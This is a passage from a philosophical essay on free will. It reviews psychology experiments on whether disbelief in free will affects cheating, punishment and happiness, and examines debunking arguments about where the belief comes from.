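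Pereboom, a more optimistic sceptic, expects that people who stopped believing in free will would feel sorrow and resolve to do better instead of feeling guilty. He and less optimistic sceptics disagree partly about how people would behave, and psychologists have tried to find out by weakening that belief.

### The cheating experiments

Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler published the best-known of these experiments in 2008. Thirty people read a passage by Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. For half of them, the passage rejected free will; for the other half, it discussed consciousness without mentioning free will. After some questionnaires, they did twenty sums on a computer and earned money for each correct answer. The experimenter told them that, because of a fault, the computer would display each answer unless they pressed the space bar. The experimenter added that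 nobody would know whether they had pressed it, but asked them to try to solve the problems honestly.

People who had read the passage against free will let the answers appear more often. The difference was 0.88 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen person from that group would have cheated more than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 73 per cent of the time.

Cheating in the first experiment meant doing nothing, so these participants may have been discouraged rather than dishonest. Vohs and Schooler therefore ran a second experiment with 122 people, who earned a dollar for each of fifteen hard problems they solved. Some participants could overpay themselves, and those who had first read fifteen statements against free will took the most money. Others who read the same statements but could not cheat earned less, so the statements had not simply made people better at the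 problems.

Newspapers and magazines reported these results widely, but the experiment had only thirty participants. With fifteen in each group, a difference has to reach about 0.75 standard deviations to count as statistically significant by the usual standard. If Crick's passage has a small effect, researchers running an experiment this small will either miss it or greatly overestimate it.

Embley, Johnson and Giner-Sorolla repeated the thirty-person experiment for a project that retested 100 psychological findings, and found no effect on cheating. This was possibly because participants found Crick's arguments hard to follow and the free will questionnaire was unreliable. For *Many Labs 5* (2020), Nicholas Buttrick and colleagues tried again with an easier text and a better questionnaire, and still found no effect.

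*Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?* (Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues, 2020) reports five studies with 2,499 people. In three, participants solved fifteen problems on paper, looked at the answers and reported their own scores, knowing that the ten highest scorers would win $10. Nobody could check an individual's score, but if disbelief in free will leads to cheating, the group that had read a text against free will should have reported higher scores on average.

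| Participants | What one group read against free will | Average score in that group | Average score in the comparison group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 283 | Crick's passage | 9.52 | 10.34 |
| 268 | Crick's passage | 9.78 | 10.08 |
| 982 | Fifteen statements | 9.88 | 10.11 |

The scores were slightly lower each time, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Crick's passage did not weaken belief in free will in these studies, so the first two rows don't show what disbelief does. The third row is more informative, because the statements did weaken the belief, by 0.15 standard deviations, and cheating didn't increase. These participants worked online for a small chance of $10, so they had less reason to cheat than people earning a dollar for each answer. But Vohs and Schooler have acknowledged that the connection is more elusive than they first thought.

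Researchers also compare people who already differ in how strongly they believe in free will. *Belief in Free Will*, an article from the existential psychology society ISSEP, describes a 2009 paper in which Roy Baumeister and colleagues found that weaker believers were less helpful. Crone and Levy (2018), in *Are Free Will Believers Nicer People?*, looked for this pattern in four studies with 921 people. Participants divided money between themselves and a charity, and in three of the studies they also rolled a die in private and reported the number to earn a bonus. Believers gave no more than disbelievers (a correlation of −0.06) and cheated no less (−0.03). The tests could detect differences in character, because people who said that being moral was central to who they were gave more (0.17) and cheated less (−0.16).

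### What 145 experiments show together

In 2022 Oliver Genschow, Emiel Cracco and colleagues, including Schooler, combined 145 experiments in which researchers had tried to change people's belief in free will. Ninety-five were unpublished, which matters because researchers are more likely to publish experiments that work. The table gives the average effects of texts, statements and videos against free will, in standard deviations.

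| What the researchers measured | Experiments | Average effect | Effect after correction for small studies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief in free will | 119 | −0.29 | −0.31 to −0.33 |
| Belief in determinism | 53 | 0.17 | 0.06 to 0.13 |
| Antisocial behaviour of all kinds | 23 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Cheating | 8 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Conformity | 6 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Recommended punishment | 9 | −0.15 | 0 |

In the experiments on behaviour, small studies tended to show large effects, while large studies showed little or nothing. We would expect this pattern if small studies that found no effect had not been published. The correction for this estimates what a very large study would have found. It isn't reliable with only six to nine studies, but even without the correction, the effects on cheating, conformity and punishment could easily be due to chance.

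The effect on belief is better established, but it is modest. If one reader of a text against free will were compared with one non-reader, the reader's belief would be weaker only about 58 per cent of the time. The effect was larger when participants had to summarise the text at once (−0.46) than at the end of the experiment (−0.14), and larger when researchers asked about free will immediately (−0.38) than after another task (−0.21).

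This pattern fits a real change of mind that fades. But some of the 0.29 may come from participants giving the answers they thought the psychologist wanted, and the 2026 registered report that guarded against this found no lasting effect.

These weak effects on belief also limit what we can learn from the experiments about behaviour. Suppose that lowering a person's belief by one standard deviation made them cheat 0.1 standard deviations more. A text that lowers belief by 0.29 standard deviations would increase cheating by about 0.03, and psychologists would need more than 30,000 participants to have a good chance of detecting that. The experiments do show that reading a page of Crick won't make someone a habitual cheat, but they can't rule out Smilansky's fear about a society that had given up the belief for good.

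### Punishment

Weaker belief in free will might also make people less keen on retribution. *Free Will and Punishment* (Shariff, Greene and colleagues, 2014) described to 46 students a man who had beaten someone to death. He would have two years of treatment that almost always worked, and both sides in the trial agreed that he would not offend again and that keeping him in prison would deter nobody else. The only reason for a longer sentence was that he deserved it. Students who had read Crick's passage against free will recommended about five years in prison after the treatment, and the others recommended about ten.

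In another study by Shariff and colleagues, 88 students read articles either about brain research or about nuclear power and headache cures. The articles on the brain never mentioned free will, but students who read them blamed a killer less and recommended shorter sentences for him. Their belief in free will was only slightly weaker, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Perhaps they thought more about whether the killer's brain had left him a choice than about whether people in general are free.

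These effects have not held up well. Monroe and colleagues weakened participants' belief in free will and found no change in how much they blamed or punished wrongdoers. In 2020 Genschow and colleagues gave professional judges a text arguing against free will, which weakened their belief but did not change their judgments. The average effect in the table, −0.15, is in the direction Shariff expected, but it is small and uncertain.

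The correlation between belief in free will and support for punishment is more secure. Among 244 Americans in Shariff's first study, stronger believers gave more weight to retribution, but not to deterring or reforming criminals. Other researchers have repeatedly found that believers favour harsher punishment. We would expect this if the belief supports a moral order based on desert, though the wish to punish may also strengthen the belief. Whether this support for punishment counts as a benefit depends on one's view of retribution, which Pereboom rejects.

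### Meaning and happiness

People who believe in free will tend to report somewhat better lives. *Believing versus disbelieving in free will*, a 2012 review by Baumeister and Lauren Brewer, links the belief to life satisfaction, a sense of meaning, self-control and low stress, all of them correlations. In some experiments, people who read arguments against free will said their lives were less meaningful.

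But most people in these studies who score low on belief are not sceptics like Pereboom. To many of them "free will" means making choices, and Pereboom doesn't deny that we make choices. St Quinton (2024), in *The Life of a Free Will Skeptic Is Still Meaningful and Satisfactory*, therefore recruited people who agreed with a definition of the sceptical view and compared them with others. The table gives average scores out of seven.

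| | Sceptics, first study (105) | Others, first study (115) | Sceptics, second study (87) | Others, second study (99) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief in free will | 1.17 | 4.74 | 1.42 | 4.65 |
| Sense of meaning | 3.95 | 4.34 | 3.80 | 4.06 |
| Satisfaction with life | 3.98 | 4.37 | 3.68 | 3.93 |

St Quinton reports no significant differences in meaning or satisfaction, and concludes that believing in free will is not important for everyone's well-being. But the sceptics scored a little lower every time, and studies of this size would more often than not miss a difference of less than about half a point. The results show that sceptics don't live in despair, but they don't rule out a modest loss of well-being.

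In a third study, St Quinton found that people who had just read a text against free will rated their lives as less meaningful and satisfying than committed sceptics did. Sceptics may have had time to get used to the idea, or to notice that they still make choices. Alternatively, people who find the idea depressing may seldom become sceptics.

*Are Free Will Believers Happier?* (2026), by Kathi Diel and colleagues, reports that people who believe more strongly in free will tend to feel better from day to day. For six days, 429 Germans answered phone messages asking whether they felt good or bad at that moment. Each extra point of belief in free will, on a seven-point scale, was associated with 15 per cent higher odds of feeling good, even after the researchers allowed for life satisfaction, self-control, religion and age. People felt good in about 79 per cent of the 9,229 reports, so an extra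 point would correspond to about 81 per cent. The researchers found a similar link among 952 people in five European countries, who said how happy they were on the days after their national team's matches at the 2024 European football championship.

This is good evidence of a small association between belief in free will and happiness. It doesn't show that the belief makes people happy, because people whose lives are going well may find it easier to believe they control them.

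Diel and colleagues tried to determine the direction of cause with an experiment on 1,053 people. One group read that science supports free will and the other that science contradicts it, and both had to imagine that this was true. They then chose statements, such as that they could or could not override their genes and surroundings, described a matching experience from their own lives, and rated how they had felt afterwards. The average rating was 5.20 out of seven in the first group and 3.25 in the second.

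The difference is very large, but the design explains it without any change of belief. People asked to remember failing to overcome an influence will remember something worse than people asked to remember overcoming one. The researchers checked whether participants understood the text's claims, but not whether they believed them. The experiment shows that people like being in control, which is a reason to want free will, but not that believing in free will improves mood.

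### How believers see themselves and each other

Krueger, who thinks belief in free will is false, reports some advantages of holding it. In his research with David Grüning, about a third of participants said they had more free will than the average person, and hardly anyone said they had less. This fits the idea that the belief supports self-worth. Psychologists have usually found that people are more likely to blame circumstances for their own behaviour than for other people's behaviour, so we might have expected participants to claim less free will than others.

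Participants who believed in free will rated other believers as more competent and more moral than disbelievers. Disbelievers showed little preference for other disbelievers. In a game where their winnings depended on another player, participants were more willing to play with someone who believed in free will, and more likely to trust that person. This preference was also strongest among believers.

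If Krueger is right, a person may gain from being known as a believer in free will, since others will do business with her more readily. Crone and Levy's results suggest that believers are no more honest than other people, so this trust may not be earned. Krueger points out that it could still do good, because people who expect cooperation are more willing to start cooperating. He also notes that players might have chosen believers because they thought them easier to cheat. A person can become known as a believer just by claiming to be one, so this advantage gives people a reason to profess the belief whether or not they hold it.

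### Whether a benefit would explain the belief

People who believe in free will are slightly happier and may be trusted more, but nobody has shown that the belief causes either, and there is no good evidence that it makes people behave better. Even a clear benefit would not show that people believe in free will in order to get it. A woman who believes her husband loves her probably sleeps better for it, but she may believe it because of how he treats her. People may likewise believe in free will because of what choosing feels like, and also find the belief pleasant.

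Most of these experiments test the wrong causal direction to answer that question. Researchers try to change the belief and see whether people's behaviour or mood changes, but if a need sustains the belief, changing the need should change the belief. To test this, an experimenter could make some people feel helpless, perhaps by giving them puzzles that can't be solved, and then ask all the participants about free will. Failing at every puzzle is, if anything, a little evidence that a person controls less than she thought. If the people made to feel helpless believed in free will more strongly than the others, need would be a better explanation than evidence.

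## What the source of a belief shows about its truth

If psychologists ran that experiment and found that feeling helpless strengthens people's belief in free will, that would not show that nobody has free will. A nervous passenger may believe that his plane will land safely because he can't bear to think otherwise, and it almost certainly will.

### Bad origins and lost support

Someone who concludes that a claim is false because of how people came to believe it commits the genetic fallacy. In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, Kahane (2011) gives the example of Karl Marx, whose views on alienation, some have speculated, may owe something to a painful skin disease. Even if they do, refuting Marx still requires finding a flaw in the reasons he gave. Nietzsche, by contrast, expected belief in God to fall away once people understood how it began.

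Nietzsche was partly right, because the origin of a belief sometimes matters. If a woman finds out that she settled on a belief by tossing a coin, she should give it up, because she has learned that she never had a reason for it, though not that it is false. Kahane calls this kind of reasoning a debunking argument. Its first premise is that a certain cause explains why the person holds the belief, and its second is that this cause is "off track", meaning that it doesn't tend to lead people to the truth. Wishful thinking is off track, and so is the love of a mother who would admire whatever her son did.

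The premise about the cause is harder to establish than it looks, because every belief has some causes unconnected with its truth. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but this is no reason to doubt relativity. A debunking argument works only if the unconnected cause rules out any influence that does lead to the truth. A wish may also prompt a person to look for reasons and find good ones that then sustain the belief.

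A cause of a belief can also be a good reason for it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of someone who believes that his friend Tom has a baby boy because he remembers that the child is called Owen. The memory both explains and justifies the belief, so it would be odd to criticize him by saying "You only believe that because you remember the name."

Nobody has yet shown that the wish to punish, or any other cause unrelated to whether free will exists, fully explains why people believe in it. But suppose someone did.

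### The effect of a motive in numbers

In *Debunking Debunking*, Bourget and Mendelovici (2023) propose that all debunking works by cancelling a person's evidence for a claim, which happens when she learns that this evidence is no more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. For example, Carlos hears that Bob got an A in Alice's class and concludes that Bob is a good student. Then he learns that Alice gives everyone an A. Bob was just as likely to get an A if he was a bad student, so the grade no longer supports Carlos's conclusion.

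We can treat the fact that people generally believe in free will as evidence in the same way. Imagine someone, Nora, who is 30 per cent confident that people have free will before she considers what anyone else thinks. She reckons there is a 90 per cent chance that people would come to believe in free will if they had it. How much their belief should impress her depends on *q*, the chance that they would believe in it even if they didn't have it. By Bayes' rule, her new confidence should be

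(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × *q*)

| Chance that people would believe in free will if they didn't have it | Nora's confidence that they have it |
| --- | --- |
| 90 per cent | 30 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 33 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 44 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 79 per cent |

If people want free will so much that they would believe in it whether or not they had it, their belief is no evidence that they have it, and Nora should keep her estimate at 30 per cent. If there is only a 50 per cent chance that they would believe in it without having it, she should raise her estimate to 44 per cent.

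If Nora had assumed that *q* was 50 per cent and psychologists then convinced her that it was 90, her confidence in free will should drop from 44 per cent to 30. Discovering a motive can therefore be a good reason to become less confident. But it only takes away the confidence that other people's belief had added. She has no reason to go below 30, because she has learned nothing that is more likely if free will doesn't exist.

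Learning that a belief has an unreliable source doesn't weaken other evidence for it. In another of Bourget and Mendelovici's examples, a random cosmic event makes Gabby believe as a child that ripe Gala apples are red, and nothing can ever change her mind. She later sees plenty of red Gala apples. When she learns about the cosmic event, what she has seen still gives her good reason to believe that they are red, although it isn't why she believes it. Similarly, if Nora finds an argument that she thinks is three times as likely to look sound if people have free will as if they don't, her confidence in free will should rise from 30 to 56 per cent, whatever her neighbours' motives.

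The calculation doesn't give Nora a starting probability. Someone who started at 80 per cent and gave other people's belief no weight would still be at 80. So even a perfect psychological account of the belief would leave people who disagree about the arguments just as far apart.

### What libertarians lose

Arguments that discredit a belief by its source most threaten libertarians who rely on intuition. Shaun Nichols defends what he calls process debunking, which *When and Why People Deem Explanations “Debunking”* describes as rejecting a belief because a defective process, such as wishful thinking, produced it. He traces the belief that choices are undetermined to people's trust in introspection, which Kozuch and Nichols (2011) also studied, rather than to a wish. People look inward, find nothing that forced their choice, and conclude that nothing did. According to a review of his book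 *Bound* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Nichols thinks introspection is such a poor guide to the causes of decisions that "our intuition of indeterminism counts for nothing", even though the mistake isn't motivated.

It is less certain that Nichols has found the right mistake. Kissel (2022), in *Thinking Reasonably about Indeterministic Choice Beliefs*, imagines seeing a thrown ball land in a potted plant just before the lights go out. We don't see what made the lights go out, but nobody concludes that nothing did. Nichols has to explain why people infer that there is no cause from not seeing one only when they look at their own choices. He appeals to evidence that people overestimate how well they understand how things work. But that evidence is about things such as locks and bicycles, which people assume to be deterministic. Kissel objects that people would have to think of their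 choices as deterministic mechanisms in order to conclude that their choices aren't deterministic.

Kissel's own explanation starts from how reasons feel. Suppose you have decided to eat something healthy and can choose between a dish high in protein, one full of vitamins and one that gives you quick energy. You have a reason to pick each dish, but your reasons don't require you to pick any particular one. Kissel suggests that people slide from "my reasons didn't compel me" to "nothing caused me to choose as I did". This explanation seems closer to what choosing is like. It also undermines the belief, since your brain may determine your choice even when your reasons don't.

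In *Libertarianism and Agentive Experience*, Capes accepts that no experience could show that free will requires indeterminism, but he thinks that feeling free gives us some reason to believe we are free. One objection is that people can feel free when they aren't, as in Carl Hempel's example of a timid man who makes a speech because a hypnotist told him to, and who sincerely says that he chose to. Capes replies that the timid man should distrust his feeling because he knows he has probably been hypnotized, but the rest of us have no such reason to distrust ours.

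Capes defends this with a comparison borrowed from other philosophers. If an animal looks like a zebra, that is good evidence that it is one, but no evidence against its being a mule with painted stripes, which would look the same. The comparison is helpful, but it favours the compatibilist. Looking like a zebra is evidence of being one because most other animals look different. Likewise, feeling free is evidence of free will if most ways of lacking free will feel different, and for compatibilists they do. Someone with a gun at his back or an addiction he hates usually knows it. For a libertarian, the main way of lacking free will is to deliberate in the ordinary way while the past fixes the outcome. This would presumably feel the same as having free will, just as the painted mule looks the same as a zebra.

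Nichols's argument does much less damage to libertarians who have grounds other than intuition. The reviewer of his book points out that he strikes them only "a glancing blow", since he offers no direct objection to their view. If the Consequence Argument is sound, it is sound whatever made people find it attractive. The reviewer also thinks Nichols can't say flatly that people lack libertarian free will, because he has shown only that their intuition doesn't support it.

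### What compatibilists and sceptics lose

Compatibilists can mostly point to abilities that anyone can check. People compare options, change their plans when they learn something new, and resist some of their desires. Even if people first believed in these abilities out of vanity, anyone could still check for them, as with Gabby's apples. Christian List's argument that behavioural scientists can't do without free will, which he also makes in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, doesn't depend on where the idea came from either.

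But most compatibilists also say that these abilities are enough for people to deserve blame, and nobody can observe whether they are. Compatibilists support this claim with judgements about cases, such as that Ted deserves a telling-off, and a wish to blame might well have shaped those judgements. Nichols, who wants to keep blame and retribution, thinks some of our moral responses need no further justification. That may be true, but it would exempt from further justification the judgements for which psychologists have the best evidence of a motive.

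The same test applies to free will sceptics. Kahane stresses that beliefs on both sides of a dispute can have debunking explanations. If a prison reformer finds scepticism convincing because he hates prisons, or Einstein because it consoled him, their belief gives nobody else a reason to accept it. Strawson's and Pereboom's arguments would remain, although both depend at some point on intuition. Nichols cites work by Jonathan Phillips and Alex Shaw suggesting that the presence of a manipulator drives people's responses to cases like Professor Plum's. If so, the intuition that Plum is innocent is weak evidence about people whom nobody has manipulated. Pereboom's example of a machine that nobody designed was meant to meet this worry, so the dispute depends on whether people still excuse Plum once they fully imagine that nobody is behind the machine.

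Debunking explanations matter most when people have no further reasons to give for a belief. Philosophers can check whether the steps of the Consequence Argument follow from one another, but when they ask whether someone deserves to suffer for what he did, they soon have only an intuition to go on. If an explanation of where the intuition came from gives them reason to distrust it, they may have no reason left for their answer.

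### Believing because people are responsible

Peter van Inwagen believes in free will without relying on how choosing feels. He once pointed out that if introspection could show that we have free will, it could also show that Martians haven't fitted our brains with devices that control every decision, which it obviously can't. He relies instead on an inference:

1. If nobody has free will, nobody is morally responsible for anything.
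2. People are morally responsible for some of what they do.
3. So some people have free will.

Van Inwagen can't answer the arguments against free will, but he thinks they must contain a flaw somewhere because it is "evident that moral responsibility does exist" (quoted in *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism*).

The inference is valid, and van Inwagen is entitled to reason from what he is surer of to what he is less sure of. Sceptics can reason in the other direction, from the absence of free will to the absence of responsibility. Since his conclusion follows from his premises, they can't say that he believes it only because he likes it, but they can ask why he is so sure of the second premise.

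In 1983 van Inwagen answered this with a story about a philosopher who had written a paper denying moral responsibility, and who said "That was a shoddy thing to do!" when someone stole his books. Van Inwagen concluded that the man didn't really believe his paper. Pereboom would say that the theft was shoddy whether or not the thief deserved to suffer for it. Even if the man did blame the thief, his outburst shows only how hard it is to stop blaming people. We would expect that difficulty if responsibility were evident, but also if angry people couldn't help believing in it, so by Bourget and Mendelovici's test the outburst is evidence for neither side.

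A motive that affected people's belief in responsibility would also weaken any belief in free will that they based on that belief. A Christian who thinks people must be responsible because God judges them has a further reason to believe in free will. In a 2008 essay, van Inwagen sets such reasons aside and considers only those that come from the problem of free will itself.

Some libertarians also reject the first premise as van Inwagen understands it, with free will as the power to choose either way. Shabo notes that Eleonore Stump and Linda Zagzebski think a responsible person must be the ultimate source of what she does, but need not have been able to do otherwise. If they are right, van Inwagen could be sure that people are responsible and still have no reason to believe they have the power to choose either way.

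### James and the right to believe

William James, who had chosen to believe in free will in 1870, argued in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that people may let their wishes decide what they believe if the evidence can't settle the matter and the choice is a genuine one. A choice is genuine in his sense if both options seem possible to the person, much depends on it, and it can't be avoided. Waiting for proof is sometimes a way of choosing. Someone who won't trust a new acquaintance until he has proof of her friendship will probably never get it, but if he assumes that she likes him, his friendliness may lead her to.

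Krueger objects that pragmatists like James wrongly infer a belief's truth from its usefulness. True beliefs tend to be useful because they guide people well, but useful beliefs aren't necessarily true. James thought he could leap a crevasse in the Alps if he believed strongly enough that he could. Krueger notes that James never tested this, and reports that people do best when their confidence matches their ability. He adds that anyone who wanted to believe in free will for its benefits would have to ask whether they were free to choose that belief.

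A belief's usefulness isn't evidence that it's true, so the measured benefits of believing in free will, such as they are, don't support the belief. But Krueger's objection doesn't refute James's 1896 argument, which was about when people have a right to believe something, not about what makes it true. The better question is whether belief in free will meets James's conditions, one of which is that the decision can't be avoided. A person has to decide whether to get up from the sofa, but she can easily go through life without deciding whether the past fixed her choice.

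James's example of friendship applies to part of the belief in free will. If Ted thinks he can leave the beer alone, he is more likely to try, and so more likely to succeed. His belief may help give him self-control, but it can't make the events in his brain undetermined if they weren't already.

A false belief might also help people learn. Philosophers call a false or badly supported belief epistemically innocent if it benefits a person's knowledge in ways she couldn't easily have had without it. Tollon argues in *Free Will as An Epistemically Innocent False Belief* that belief in free will is innocent in this way. For example, a student who thinks her conclusions are up to her may check them more carefully. This is a reason not to scold people for the belief, but the belief can have these benefits and still be false.

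### Whether denying free will defeats itself

Epicurus thought a determinist couldn't consistently criticise anyone for disagreeing with him. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane made a more serious charge in 1927, writing that if the motions of atoms in his brain wholly determined his thinking, he would have no reason to suppose that his beliefs were true, and so no reason to suppose that his brain was made of atoms. This is a debunking argument against determinism. On this view, atoms cause the belief, and they move as they do whether or not it is true.

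Kahane's account shows what is wrong with Haldane's argument. All beliefs have causes, and what matters is whether those causes tend to lead to the truth. The laws of physics fix what appears on a calculator's screen, but it still shows 12 when you enter 7 + 5, and it would have shown 13 if you had entered 7 + 6. Similarly, Ted believes that there is one beer left because he looked in the fridge. If the fridge had been empty, he would have believed something else. Determinism doesn't break this connection between what is in the fridge and what he believes, and an undetermined step between looking and believing could only make it less reliable. Haldane withdrew the argument in the 1950s.

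This reply shows that determined reasoning can follow the evidence, not that it always does. Ted can quickly find out whether he is wrong about the beer by opening the fridge, but nobody can check a belief about determinism so easily. People on both sides therefore have more reason to worry about what shaped their opinions on determinism than about what shaped beliefs like Ted's.

Robert Lockie defends a newer version of the argument in *Free Will and Epistemology*. He starts from the idea that a justified belief is one that a person ought to hold, or at least may hold. Someone ought to do something only if she can do it. So if determinism means that people can't believe otherwise than they do, it makes no sense to say that they ought to believe in determinism or are justified in believing it. But when Ted looks into a full fridge, he can't help believing that it is full, and his belief is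 very well justified. We can judge how well a belief fits the evidence without supposing that the believer had a choice.

Even if Lockie's argument worked, it would show only that nobody could justifiably deny free will. A claim can be true of someone even if she could never justifiably believe it of herself. A newborn baby, for example, may have no justified beliefs, but nobody could justifiably believe that she herself had none. The argument also wouldn't apply to most sceptics today, who don't rely on determinism and who deny that people deserve blame, not that they can follow reasons.

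### What would count as evidence for free will

The economist Bryan Caplan accuses the researchers, rather than the believers, of bias. In a 2014 post on Econlib, he praised a book by Alfred Mele about why science hasn't disproved free will, but wished Mele had gone further. Caplan thinks scientists who study free will play "Heads I win, tails I break even" by announcing some results as evidence against free will but never saying beforehand what would count in its favour.

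Mele described some results that could count as evidence. The experimenters asked some people to decide exactly when and where they would do something, and didn't ask this of others.

| What people had to do | Those who decided on a time and place | Others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women who wanted to examine their breasts within a month | 100 per cent did it | 53 per cent |
| People told of the benefits of exercise, to exercise within a week | 91 per cent | 39 per cent |
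| Recovering drug addicts, to write a CV by the end of the day | 80 per cent | none |

These large differences are hard to explain if conscious intentions never affect what people do. They support the kind of free will that compatibilists defend, but not the libertarian kind, because a decision made in the morning could cause someone to write a CV in the afternoon even if earlier events had determined both.

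Caplan's complaint rests on the rule of probability that if one result of an experiment would make a claim more likely, the opposite result must make it less likely. So if no possible result would support free will, none could count against it.

If finding certain evidence would count against free will, failing to find it should count in favour, but the two effects needn't be the same size. Suppose someone is 50 per cent confident in free will, and scientists look for brain activity that settles a decision before the person makes it. Say they have a 20 per cent chance of seeming to find it if there is no free will, and a 2 per cent chance if there is. If they seem to find it, her confidence should fall to about 9 per cent. If they don't, it should rise only to about 55 per cent. Researchers who announce the first result but not the second leave out some evidence, but not much.

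The researchers' silence also doesn't mean that their results are worthless. Caplan can reasonably ignore the conclusions of a scientist who would have drawn them whatever happened, for the same reason that Carlos should ignore Alice's grades. But other people can examine the recordings and decide what they show, as they can with Marx's reasons.

Some defenders of free will are open to the same complaint. Van Inwagen would keep his belief even if scientists proved determinism. If such a proof would not change his confidence in free will at all, evidence that the brain is undetermined can't raise it.
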